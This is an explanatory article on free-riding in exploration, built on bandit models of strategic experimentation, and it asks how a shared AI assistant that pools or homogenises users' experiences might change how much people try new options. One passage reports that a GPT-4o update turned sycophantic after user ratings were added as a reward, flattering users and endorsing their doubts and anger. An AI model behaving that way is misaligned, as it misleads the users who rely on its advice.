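# Free-riding on exploration when everyone consults the same AI assistant

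## Why trying something new benefits other people

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs a person can learn only by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why researchers call the options arms. A gambler in front of a row of machines does not know which one pays best, and any coin used to test another machine can't go into the one that has paid best so far. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), the original motivation was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which have to produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

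When many people face the same choice and can see one another's results, each trial teaches everybody, but the person who made it bears the loss alone if it goes badly. Economists who model this situation generally find that people try too few new things, because each would rather let somebody else go first. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are a new setting for this problem, since one system can advise a very large number of people and could in principle gather what they all find out.

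A runner with a sore knee can choose between two exercise routines. Stretching is familiar and reliably brings relief worth 5 points a week. A newer strengthening routine brings 8 points a week if it suits this kind of injury and nothing if it doesn't. Stretching is the safe arm, an option with a known payoff, and strengthening is the risky arm. The runner's belief is the probability, given present knowledge, that the risky arm is good. If this belief is one half, strengthening brings 4 points a week on average, so a runner who cares only about this week will stretch. Choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge is called exploitation. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from the result.

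Suppose that one week is enough to show whether strengthening works, and that the knee will need attention for 20 weeks. The runner loses 1 point on average in the first week of the trial. But half the time, the trial reveals a routine that is 3 points a week better for the remaining 19 weeks. The average later gain is 28.5 points, so the runner should try it. More generally, with N weeks to go, a trial is worthwhile whenever the runner's belief that strengthening works is above 5/(3N + 5). This threshold is the cut-off belief, below which the runner gives up on the risky arm. It is 62.5% with one week left and just under 8% with 20.

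Suppose that instead of one runner there are 20, who all read the same forum and each have the problem for one week. The totals stay the same, but if the first runner tries strengthening, that runner loses 1 point on average and the other 19 get the gain. A one-week runner needs a belief of 62.5% to try strengthening, and the first runner's belief is only 50%, so the first runner stretches. The next runner does too, because nothing new has appeared on the forum. A planner, meaning an imagined decision maker who maximizes the total payoff of all users, would have had the first runner try strengthening at any belief above 8%.

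Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from using it. The result of a trial comes close to meeting both conditions. A thousand runners can read the same post about a strengthening exercise, and others may learn the result even if the person who tried it says nothing. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes people who learn from what others do when they cannot see how it turned out. For example, a neighbour who is still doing the exercise after a month suggests by doing so that it helps. If the exercise does nothing, only the person who tried it loses a week, and they cannot easily charge strangers for the news, although it saves each of them a week.

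Free-riding means letting others explore and using what they learn. Slivkins expects too little exploration because people tend to be short-sighted, and those who do look ahead prefer to leave exploring to others. In formal models, even players who care a great deal about the future have this second motive, and *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes an "incentive to free-ride on information generated by others".

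### How everyone can settle on the worse option

The runners had a safe arm, but exploration can fail without one. Slivkins describes a simple case with two options whose payoffs, μ₁ and μ₂, are unknown but fixed, so a single try of either option reveals its payoff exactly. Everyone starts from the same prior, the spread of values each payoff might take before anyone has tried anything. The two payoffs are independent, so learning one gives no information about the other, and option 1 looks better on average (E[μ₁] > E[μ₂]). People arrive one after another, choose once, and tell everyone who comes later exactly what they got.

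The first person takes option 1 and publishes μ₁. The second person compares μ₁, which is now known, with the average E[μ₂], which is unchanged. If μ₁ > E[μ₂], the second person also takes option 1, which reveals nothing new. Everyone after that faces the same comparison, so nobody ever tries option 2, however high μ₂ is.

Suppose option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 4 to 8 points, and option 2 anything from 0 to 10, so that the averages are 6 and 5. Three times in four, option 1 turns out to be worth more than 5 and everyone stays with it. Option 2 is better in 35% of those cases, so the population settles permanently on the worse option about 26% of the time. A volunteer who tried option 2 would give up 1.5 points on average, so no one has a reason to go first. Each later person would gain 0.65 points on average, because they could copy a good result and ignore a bad one.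 With three later people, the combined gain would exceed the volunteer's loss, and with ten thousand it would be 6,500 points.

Oddly, later users are better placed to choose when option 1 disappoints. If its payoff is below 5, the second person switches, both payoffs become public, and everyone afterwards picks the better option.

Nobody in this example makes a mistake or hides a result, and publication is free, instant and exact. More publicity would not help, because nobody has tried option 2 and so there are no results to publicize. In real populations, some people enjoy novelty and some hold unusual beliefs. Here, one such person trying option 2 would be enough to give everyone else the information they lack. When results are noisy, one person may not be enough. Learning failures, in which a population settles permanently on a worse option because it tried the better one too little,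 also occur in less artificial models.

The usual measure of the damage is regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Over T choices, Slivkins writes it as

R(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total payoff].

In the population that never tries a better option 2, every new arrival adds the same loss, so a population 100 times larger has 100 times the regret. A planner can do much better, even with noisy results. Slivkins analyses a procedure that assigns the two options at random until the data show with high confidence which is better, then assigns that one to everyone else. Ignoring logarithmic terms, its regret grows at worst with the square root of T, so 100 times as many people have only about 10 times the regret. No procedure can improve on that rate in the worst case. If the planner instead fixes the amount of exploration before seeing any results, the rate is T^(2/3),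 which gives about 22 times the regret. Exploring still causes some loss, but the loss per person shrinks as the population grows.

### Three effects of a shared assistant

A shared assistant is one AI system, or several that give nearly the same answers, advising a whole population. It could affect exploration in three ways that are easy to confuse.

One approach is to pool what users have learned, as review sites already do. Slivkins models an adviser who cannot force anyone to do anything but knows more than any single user because it has collected the experience of many. Pooling makes each trial more valuable because more people can use the result, but for the same reason it can make waiting for other people's trials more attractive. In the two-option example, pooling was already perfect, and it did not lead to more trials of option 2.

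A source can give many users the same recommendation without pooling their experiences, as a printed guidebook does. If the book recommends stretching, most of its readers will stretch, including some who would otherwise have followed a hunch and tried something else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) refers to "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". The same question can get different answers because a model picks among several plausible next words with an element of randomness, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. But this randomness does not favour the options people know least about, and two runners may well get the same routine in different words.

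The third channel is effort. A runner who would have read up on knees and experimented for a few weeks can now get an answer from the assistant in seconds. The answer may be good, but other people lose the by-products of the search, such as a question on a public forum that a hundred of them would have read. This can happen even if the assistant gives every user different advice and its provider pools no information across users.

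These channels can have opposite effects. Better pooling raises the value of a trial, while a uniform recommendation reduces the number of different things people try. Anyone who claims that AI advice raises or lowers exploration should therefore specify the channel.

### What providers find out about the results

How much an assistant can pool from its users' experiences depends on what it learns about the results. In Slivkins's model, the adviser observes both the user's choice and its payoff at the end of every round. A navigation app comes close to this because it can time the drive it suggested. A chatbot provider mostly sees text. Documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 describe four ways that information about an outcome might return: ratings, conversations, later public writing, and memory.

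Ratings are the most direct way for one user's experience to affect the assistant that others use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that even users who have opted out of training can press thumbs up or thumbs down, and that the entire conversation may then be used for training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers state that when users who have turned off activity saving send feedback, it includes their last 24 hours of chats. Such ratings can affect a model quite strongly. OpenAI added them as a training reward in an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. The company concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

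Few people press the rating buttons, however. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant, and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant and counted 65 explicit dislikes, against more than 10,000 cases in which a user repeated a request. They explain that rating an answer does almost nothing for the current task and brings the user little immediate benefit. Reporting is therefore a small public good that is itself subject to free-riding. The two-option example leaves this problem out because it assumes that publishing a result takes no effort.

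The ratings that users do give contain little information about outcomes. Users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) often resorted to vague requests such as "Improve the flow". Nam and colleagues caution that reactions reflect what the user perceived, and that a user may be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. Ratings are even less informative when users give them before trying the advice, as when a runner rates an exercise plan just after reading it.

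Conversations give AI companies more to learn from. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether their chats and coding sessions may be used to train new models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists permitted chats and explicit feedback among the possible training data. Google uses saved chats for training, and its human reviewers read some of them to judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. Much workplace use does not feed into training, because OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default and Anthropic's 2025 change does not cover its commercial services.

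Chats about programming do contain outcomes, because a developer can run the suggested code within minutes and come back with an error message or thanks. Nam and colleagues quote one developer who reported that a suggestion had fixed the problem, but they could detect positive or negative sentiment in only about 8% of turns. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) searched users' follow-up messages for implied feedback and found it useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

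An outcome can also reach an assistant indirectly, through training data. The runner writes on a forum that strengthening worked, a crawler collects the page, and a later model trains on it. OpenAI names public forums, blogs and posts among its sources, and Anthropic reports crawling the web for Opus 5 from March 2024 until July 2026, the month of the model's release. This route has the advantage that it can include results from people who have never used an assistant. However, it depends on someone posting their result, and the post may not mention whose advice they followed.

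An assistant's memory mainly makes a person's trials more useful to that person. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature that carries details from a user's past chats, files and connected apps into that user's later answers. A runner who mentioned in March that strengthening exercises hurt may get different advice in June. Other runners could benefit only if OpenAI uses the remembered information to improve its models, which it may do if the user has left the relevant setting on.

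Many outcomes are never reported through any of these routes. In December 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its tool for studying usage showed only what happened within conversations, so it used interviews to learn what happened afterwards. This gap matters most for advice whose results take a long time to appear, and people often ask for such advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them to about 639,000 from unique users, and identified those seeking personal guidance. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 27% of the guidance conversations concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. A change of career can take years to judge, and by then the user may have no reason to tell the assistant how it went.

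Better follow-up would solve only part of this problem. In Slivkins's model, each round reveals the payoff of the option the user chose and nothing about the other. If every runner who asks the assistant ends up stretching, even a complete record of how their knees fared would contain no results for strengthening.

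## How much a group of far-sighted users explores

The runners on the forum explored too little because each had the problem for only one week. It is less obvious whether people whose problem lasts for years, and who would explore even when alone, will explore enough when they can all see one another's results. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives the standard model of this situation, which is simple enough to solve with formulas.

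### The exponential bandit

Each of N users divides their time between a safe arm, which yields s points per unit of time, and a risky arm, which is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad risky arm yields nothing, while a good one yields lump sums of points at random moments. Somebody who uses a good risky arm full-time receives on average λ lump sums per unit of time, for an average of g points per unit of time, which is more than s. Everyone starts with the same belief p that the risky arm is good, and everyone sees what the others do and what they get.

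A bad arm never pays, so the first lump sum anyone receives proves that the arm is good. This is called a breakthrough, and after it everyone uses the risky arm permanently. The word "exponential" refers to the probability distribution of the waiting time until a breakthrough. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities that try a new drug and share their results, where the first success shows all of them that the drug works. For the runners, a suitable strengthening routine would occasionally bring a sudden, unmistakable improvement, and an unsuitable one never would.

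Users discount the future at a rate r, which can be thought of as the rate at which the problem goes away by itself. The cut-offs below depend on r and λ only through their ratio, μ = r/λ, which is small when users are patient or when breakthroughs come quickly. If μ = 1, a lone user who spends all their time on a good risky arm has an even chance of a breakthrough before the problem goes away.

### How the belief falls

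Users learn something even when nothing happens. Suppose that K of them are on the risky arm for a short time dt. If the arm is good, the chance that none of them has a breakthrough is 1 − Kλdt. If the arm is bad, that chance is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new belief as

p(1 − Kλdt) / (1 − p + p(1 − Kλdt)).

For a very short dt, this means that the belief changes by

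dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt,

or dp = −λp(1 − p)dt if only one person is exploring. The belief falls fastest when it is one half. It falls slowly when users are already nearly sure either way.

The odds against the arm being good, Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p, are easier to follow than the probability p that it is good. Without a breakthrough, these odds grow by a factor of e^(λA), where A is the total time that all users have spent on the risky arm. It doesn't matter who explores or how many do so at once, so ten users exploring for one day lower the belief exactly as far as one user exploring for ten days.

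### Where a lone user stops, and where a planner would

A user on the risky arm expects gp points per unit of time and gives up s, so exploring loses s − gp. If the belief p is above s/g, this loss is negative, and even a user who cares only about today will choose the risky arm. Below s/g, only future gains can justify exploring.

Consider a lone user who is about to give up and is deciding whether to go on for one more moment. The chance of a breakthrough is λp per unit of time. A breakthrough would raise the user's income from s to g permanently, and at a discount rate of r this is worth (g − s)/r today. The benefit of exploring is therefore λp(g − s)/r, or p(g − s)/μ, per unit of time. The user should stop when this benefit has fallen to the level of the cost:

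p(g − s)/μ = s − gp.

Solving for p gives the lone user's cut-off belief:

p₁* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

A planner for N users faces the same cost each time one person explores, but a breakthrough now raises the income of all N. The benefit is N times as large, and the planner's cut-off is

p_N* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

The planner also never has some users explore while others wait. If the group gains more from exploring than it gives up, everyone should explore at once to get the answer sooner, and otherwise nobody should. Dividing everything in the formula by N shows that the planner for N users stops exploring exactly where a lone user N times as patient would.

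Suppose s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, and everyone starts with a belief of one half. At the stopping point, a lone user's benefit from exploring is p and the cost is 1 − 2p. These are equal at a belief of 1/3, so the user stops there. For the planner, the benefit is Np, so the planner stops at a belief of 1/(N + 2), which is 1/12 with 10 users and 1/102 with 100.

Stopping at a cut-off means sometimes abandoning an option that is in fact good. The exploring has to raise the odds against from Ω(p₀) at the start to Ω(p_c) at the cut-off, and Keller and colleagues show that this takes a total time of

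(ln Ω(p_c) − ln Ω(p₀))/λ.

The chance that a good arm yields no breakthrough in that time is Ω(p₀)/Ω(p_c). In this example, the odds against the arm being good start at 1 to 1. A lone user stops when the odds reach 2 to 1, and so misses a good arm half the time. The planner for 10 users continues until the odds reach 11 to 1, and misses a good arm one time in 11. The planner for 100 users misses a good arm one time in 101.

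The planner has each user explore less as the group grows. A lone user tries the risky arm for 0.69 times the average wait for a breakthrough on a good arm before giving up. With 10 users, the planner has each of them try it for 0.24 times that wait, and with 100 users, less than 0.05 times.

### Why self-interested users stop early

In practice nobody can order the users to follow the planner's scheme. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no user can do better by changing only their own plan. Most of the literature is on Markov equilibria, in which each user's action depends only on the current shared belief. This restriction rules out threats such as "if you skip your turn, I'll never explore again".

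No Markov equilibrium achieves what the planner achieves. Suppose ten users are following the planner's scheme in the example and the belief has fallen to 1/5. Each user gives up 0.6 points per unit of time by exploring. The planner would have them continue, but the private benefit to any one user is only about 0.07, because the other nine are exploring anyway and one more person speeds up learning only a little. That user does better to switch to the safe arm and wait for news.

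In symbols, let u(p) be the payoff a user can expect at belief p, per unit of time. The private benefit of exploring is

b = (p/μ)[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)].

The term g − u(p) is the gain from a breakthrough, which is smaller when other people's exploration has already raised u(p). The last term is the loss in expected payoff as the belief falls without a breakthrough. A self-interested user compares b with the whole payoff given up by exploring, s − gp, while the planner compares it with only 1/N of that amount. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) uses this difference to give a very short proof of the inefficiency, by showing that the payoffs from the planner's scheme do not solve the equation for a self-interested user's best choice.

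Users explore less than the planner would have them do. Since they are all alike, we start with the equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Keller and colleagues prove that there is exactly one, and that exploration in it stops at the lone user's cut-off of 1/3, however many users there are. It can't stop earlier, because if everybody else gave up at a belief of 40%, for example, any user would be better off carrying on alone. It can't go on longer, because a user who explored below 1/3 would need some benefit beyond their own chance of a breakthrough, such as leading other people to explore. But the belief falls until there is a breakthrough, which makes the others less willing to explore, and after a breakthrough there is nothing left to learn from them. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe a player at such beliefs as being on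 his own. This argument relies on the breakthrough being conclusive. When it isn't, one user's exploration can encourage others.

A hundred users therefore explore no more in total than one would, and they miss a good option just as often. The table gives the results for the example. Its payoffs are averages per user per unit of time, calculated from the formulas of Keller and colleagues. A user who always chose the safe arm would get 1, and one who knew from the start whether the risky arm was good would average 1.5.

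| Users | Cut-off, equilibrium | Cut-off, planner | Good option missed, equilibrium | Good option missed, planner | Payoff, equilibrium | Payoff, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.147 | 1.192 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1.153 | 1.358 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/102 | 1/2 | 1/101 | 1.153 | 1.473 |

Users gain something from being in a group, because they share the burden of exploring and can always ignore the others. But the second user brings almost all of this gain. The equilibrium payoff never rises above 1.154, even with a million users, while the planner's approaches 1.5.

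More patience makes everybody explore more, but users in equilibrium still explore less than the planner would have them do. If μ is 0.1 instead of 1, a lone user and a group of ten in equilibrium both miss a good option only one time in 11, while the planner for that group would miss it one time in 101. In general, the planner's chance of missing a good option is (μ + 1)/(μ + N) times the equilibrium chance. This ratio is close to 1/N for very patient users.

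### The amount of exploration and its speed

Two groups can explore the same amount at very different speeds. The amount is the total time that users spend on the risky arm, and it determines how likely they are to miss a good option. The speed, which Keller and colleagues call the intensity, is the number of users on the risky arm at a given moment. Delay makes users worse off because they discount the future and because those on the safe arm are missing out if the risky arm is good.

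In the symmetric equilibrium, users explore too slowly as well as too little. They all explore full-time while the belief is high, but below a certain threshold each divides their time between the two arms. In the example, this threshold is a belief of about 46% with two users and 49% with ten, so users in larger groups start to cut back earlier.

Users divide their time because each would rather wait if all the others explored full-time, and would rather explore if none of them did. In equilibrium, the others together explore just enough to leave each user indifferent between the arms. That amount is (u(p) − s)/(s − gp), and it doesn't depend on the number of users. When more users join, each explores less, which is why additional users add so little to the payoffs in the table.

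At a belief of 40%, a lone user in the example would explore full-time, and the planner would have all ten users do so. In the symmetric equilibrium, the ten together do about 15% of one person's full-time exploration at that belief. Once the belief is below about 45%, the ten explore more slowly as a group than one of them would alone. A lone user goes from a belief of 1/2 to the cut-off of 1/3 in 0.69 units of time. The ten need about 0.72 units to reach 40% and about 4 to reach 36%.

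They never quite reach 1/3. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, an earlier version of the same work, prove that exploration in this equilibrium dwindles as the belief nears the cut-off but never stops. The 50% chance of missing a good option is therefore a long-run limit, and at any given date the share of groups that have not yet found a good option is higher. Cripps and colleagues compare this with joint research papers, on which each co-author spends less and less time without ever formally giving up.

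### Taking turns

Users can do better if they stop behaving alike. Suppose there are two users, Ana and Ben, with the same numbers as before. In one equilibrium, both explore full-time until the belief falls from 50% to about 46%. Then Ana explores alone until it is just under 44%, while Ben waits. After that they swap, and Ben explores alone until it reaches 1/3. If there is still no breakthrough, both give up.

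Ben does three-quarters of the exploring and gets an average payoff of 1.143, against 1.190 for Ana. But the mean of their two payoffs, 1.167, is higher than the 1.147 each would get in the symmetric equilibrium. The amount of exploration is the same in both cases, but Ana and Ben finish sooner here, after 0.61 units of time.

Keller and colleagues show that no Markov equilibrium has every user follow a simple cut-off rule, so there is no such equilibrium in which Ana stops early and Ben does all the rest. Cripps and colleagues explain the swap by looking at what each user wants just before the last stretch. Ben will have to do the exploring in that stretch, so he prefers to wait. Ana will benefit from it without exploring herself, so she is willing to explore for a while to bring it closer.

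The same pattern holds with more users. As the belief falls, the number exploring drops in steps from everyone to no one, with users switching roles along the way. If each user changes arms only finitely many times, someone must be the last to explore, and that user stops at the same belief as a lone user would. All these equilibria therefore have the same amount of exploration, but they differ in speed. Sharing the exploration more equally keeps more users exploring at lower beliefs, which raises the total payoff. Even the most unequal of these equilibria has a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at beliefs where users in the latter divide their time between arms.

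Keller and colleagues also found an exception to the lone user's cut-off. If users can swap roles infinitely often in a finite time, with shorter and shorter turns, nobody is the last to explore. Each user explores a little because a failure lowers the belief to the point where the next person's turn begins. If somebody shirks, the belief doesn't change and the next turn doesn't start. The group can therefore get as close as it likes to the planner's cut-off, but more slowly, because only one person explores at a time near the end. With ten users in the example, going from a belief of 1/3 nearly to 1/12 would take about 1.7 units of time instead of the planner's 0.17.

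Real people probably could not do this, since the turns would soon be shorter than any actual trial. Hörner and colleagues call these equilibria "continuous-time quirks" and point out that they have no equivalent when time passes in steps.

### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

The model predicts how much the group will explore much more firmly than how fast, because its many equilibria differ mostly in speed.

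*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* includes a version in which two players take turns to choose an arm and all results are public. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Markov or not, the number of failed trials before the players give up is exactly the number that a lone player would make. Only the timing varies. A simple case shows the temptation to wait. Suppose that one more failure would push the belief below the lone player's cut-off. If the player whose move it is explores and fails, that is the end of it. If the player passes, the belief is unchanged and the other one will make the trial instead. Passing saves the cost and loses only a little time, so it pays whenever the trial is a sacrifice in the short run. (When players can't see each other's results, the conclusion changes, and they explore more.)

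Better coordination doesn't increase the amount of exploration either. An earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, considers players who can communicate through a mediator. If results are public, they still stop at the lone player's cut-off. They have no reason to take on the burden of exploring further, and a mediator who only passes on messages cannot give them one.

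The players don't have to be identical either. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studies two players who are not equally good at exploring the risky arm. All the Markov equilibria of their game have the same amount of exploration and differ only in how soon the players can expect an answer.

Without the Markov restriction, players can respond to what others did in the past. Hörner and colleagues show that they can then all explore at full speed, or very nearly, down to the lone player's cut-off. With conclusive breakthroughs, they still cannot explore past that cut-off. So the slow, dwindling exploration of the symmetric equilibrium depends on the Markov restriction, but the failure of larger groups to explore more in total does not.

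### A laboratory test

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people play this game for money at a university in Sydney, in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. The starting belief that the risky arm was good was one half. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which has the same effect as discounting. With these numbers, the lone player's cut-off is 23%, and the planner's is 10% for two players and 5% for three.

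In some groups, the risky arm was either good for everybody or bad for everybody, as in the model. In the control groups, each person's risky arm was good or bad independently, so people could see each other's results but learned nothing from them about their own arm. Before any breakthrough, pairs who shared the same type of risky arm spent 59% of their time on it, compared with 82% for control pairs. For groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%.

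This difference could arise without any free-riding, because people who share results see more failures, so they become pessimistic sooner and stop earlier. Hoelzemann and Klein calculated that players who never held back above the lone player's cut-off would have spent 61% of their time on the risky arm in pairs and 52% in threes, close to the observed figures. Comparing people at the same belief gives better evidence of free-riding. In the range of beliefs just above the lone player's cut-off, where at least one player waits in the Markov equilibria, people with a common arm explored significantly less than those in the control groups.

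They also switched arms more often, followed simple cut-off rules less often, and spent more time with exactly one person exploring. This looks more like Ana and Ben taking turns than like everybody exploring together until a common stopping point. People with a common arm also earned more, so they did use what the others found out. Hoelzemann and Klein do not suppose that anybody computed an equilibrium, but people did explore less as the failures mounted. Groups of two and three are too small to test the model's most striking prediction, that a hundred people together would explore no more than one person would alone.

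## When free-riding weakens or disappears

In the exponential bandit, one breakthrough settles the question and everyone sees every result, so a hundred users explore no more in total than one would. If good news comes gradually, or if people can't see one another's results, a group can explore more than a lone user, and in some cases as much as the planner would choose.

### How exploring can encourage others

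Most real evidence is weaker than a breakthrough. A runner's knee may feel slightly better after a week of strengthening exercises, which makes it more likely that they work but doesn't prove it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied groups who learn from such evidence, with payoffs that fluctuate continuously around an unknown average. They found an "encouragement effect" that counteracts free-riding, in which the prospect that others will explore later gives a user a reason to explore now.

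Suppose most runners on the forum have gone back to stretching, and one of them does another week of strengthening. If that runner's knee improves a little, everyone becomes more confident that strengthening works, and some of the others try it again. Their results are useful to the first runner, who still doesn't know whether it works. The extra week therefore gives the first runner one result directly and a chance of several more from the others' experiments. If the week goes badly, the others keep stretching, as they would have done anyway.

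This works only if good news makes other people explore more and still leaves something to learn from them. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that a conclusive breakthrough leaves nothing more to learn, because it resolves all uncertainty.

Hörner and colleagues give an example with five users in which good news is informative but inconclusive. The safe arm yields 1 point per unit of time. The risky arm pays lump sums of 1.5 points, on average once per unit of time if it is good and once every five units if it is bad. A lump sum raises a 45% belief that the risky arm is good to about 80%. A lone user stops exploring when the belief falls to 45.5%, and the planner would stop at 27.0%. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the five users stop at 45.0%, so the encouragement effect closes only 0.5 percentage points of the 18.5-point gap between the lone user and the planner.

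### Punishing people who stop exploring

Users can do much better if they respond to how others have behaved in the past. In the general model of Hörner and colleagues, the payoff from the risky arm over a short time dt is

dX = α dt + σ dZ + h dN.

The first term is a steady flow, the second is continuous random noise (a diffusion), and the third is an occasional lump sum. If the steady flow α is higher for a good arm than for a bad one, users learn a little at every moment, as in Bolton and Harris's model. Hörner and colleagues prove that in that case there are equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to the planner's, if users can revise their choices often enough.

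These equilibria rely on a threat. Normally, everyone explores until the belief falls almost to the planner's cut-off. If one user takes the safe arm too early, then from the next period nobody explores unless the belief is close to certainty. This punishment phase continues if someone breaks its rules. Otherwise, a public random draw decides when normal exploration resumes. The punishment also hurts users who did nothing wrong. Users can punish someone only by withholding information, which leaves that person no worse off than a lone user.

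The threat that others will stop exploring if one user skips a turn matters most at beliefs between the planner's cut-off and the lone user's. A user who skipped a turn there wouldn't want to explore alone after the others stopped, so skipping ends all exploration. A member of a group of five therefore chooses between five people exploring and none, rather than between five and four. Each user then weighs what they give up by exploring against the benefit of everyone's exploration, which is the same comparison the planner makes.

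This could fail if good news is so unlikely in the next period that losing access to it hardly matters, or so good that the offender would explore alone afterwards. Continuous noise avoids both problems. Over a short period of length Δ, the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall, and its typical movement is proportional to √Δ. Skipping a turn saves an amount proportional to Δ. In the proof, the expected loss from skipping is at least proportional to Δ^(3/4), which shrinks more slowly as Δ falls. If Δ is 1/10,000, for example, Δ^(3/4) is 1/1,000. The loss therefore outweighs the saving when periods are short enough. The belief also moves so little in one period that it almost certainly stays in the range where nobody wants to explore alone.

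If all the information comes from lump sums, the chance of good news in one period is proportional to Δ, so the loss from skipping a turn shrinks as fast as the saving, and either may be larger. Hörner and colleagues show that the group can match the planner only if a lump sum at the planner's cut-off leaves the belief at or below the lone user's cut-off. In the five-user example, a lump sum would raise the belief from 27% to 65%, above the lone user's cut-off of 45.5%. The users therefore can't keep exploring down to 27%, but they can reach 39.9%. At a belief of 45%, this gives them 52.5% of the gain from full cooperation, while the symmetric Markov equilibrium gives them none. When a single lump sum is conclusive, no threat works after it arrives, and the cut-off returns to the lone user's.

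When news is inconclusive, larger groups cooperate more easily. The planner's cut-off falls as the group grows, and a lump sum that arrives when the belief is very low still leaves it fairly low. Under Hörner and colleagues' condition, 15 users would be enough in this example to do as well as the planner could.

### Whether a large population could use this threat

Mathematically, the group could have a million members. Anonymity is not an obstacle in itself either. Since everyone stops exploring together, users need to know only that somebody skipped a turn, not who it was.

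But they do need to know that, and the model assumes that everyone sees all choices and payoffs without error. It also doesn't account for accidents. Suppose each user has a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a turn by mistake in any given period. The chance that somebody does is 0.5% in a group of five but over 99.99% among 10,000 users, so in the larger group the punishment would start almost immediately. The group could decide to overlook a few missed turns, but then one more deliberate absence would usually not trigger the punishment, and users would again gain by free-riding.

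The users also have to keep making choices, because somebody who makes only one or two has little to fear from later punishment. They all have to understand the same plan and follow the same random draw. Hörner and colleagues stress that their results hold only when the time between choices is short, whereas a runner may need weeks to judge an exercise routine. A few firms that watch one another closely might nearly meet these conditions. People who consult a chatbot generally don't know what its other users chose, so they would not notice if somebody stopped exploring.

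### When people see choices but not results

When a neighbour keeps doing strengthening exercises, others can see the choice but not its result. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (a revised version of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*), analyse this situation for two players who take turns. They find that players explore at least as much when results are private as when they are public, and sometimes more than the planner would want.

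Suppose that the safe arm yields nothing and that Ana or Ben loses 1 point each time they try the risky arm. A good risky arm yields 4 points on half of all tries, and a bad one never yields any. Ana chooses first in each round and Ben second, and after each round the problem has a 50% chance of ending. The formulas of Renault and colleagues then give a cut-off of 40% for a lone player and about 31% for the planner.

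In this example, the starting belief is 48%. If results are public and Ana tries the risky arm and fails, the belief falls to 32% and neither of them tries again, although the planner would have had Ben try once too. If results are private, Ben knows that Ana tried but not that she failed. She would have tried in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice and his belief stays at 48%. At that belief, a try loses him only 0.04 points on average, and he does better to try now than to wait and see whether Ana continues in the next round, which she will do if she succeeded. If he fails as well, both give up. There is therefore an equilibrium with two trials, as many as the planner would choose.

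Private results can also lead to too many trials. If the starting belief is 45%, one failure lowers it to 29%, and the planner would stop there. But Ana and Ben still have an equilibrium in which both try.

Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, players try a bad arm at least as many times as they would if results were public. A player who sees the other continue knows that the other may have had a hidden success, so the player is never more pessimistic than if all the failures had been public. The players can't encourage each other this way forever, because if Ana would continue whatever her results, Ben learns nothing from seeing her continue, and his own failures eventually persuade him to stop.

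Hidden results also give players a motive to mislead each other. If Ana has failed, she can try again to make Ben think she succeeded. Ben may then try again himself. If he succeeds, he will keep using the risky arm, and Ana will learn from this that the arm is good. She then has the information from two more trials after running only one of them herself.

Renault and colleagues calculate the belief at which such a bluff is just worth its cost, if Ben would respond with one more try and would otherwise stop. They call it the encouragement cut-off:

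p̂ = c(1 − δ) / (c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))).

Here c is the cost of a try, λ is the chance that a good arm pays on any one try, g is the average net gain from trying a good arm, and δ is the weight that players give to the next round. With the numbers above, p̂ is 38%, slightly below the lone player's 40%. After one failure, Ana's belief is only 32%, so she has no reason to bluff and Ben can assume that her behaviour reflects what she believes.

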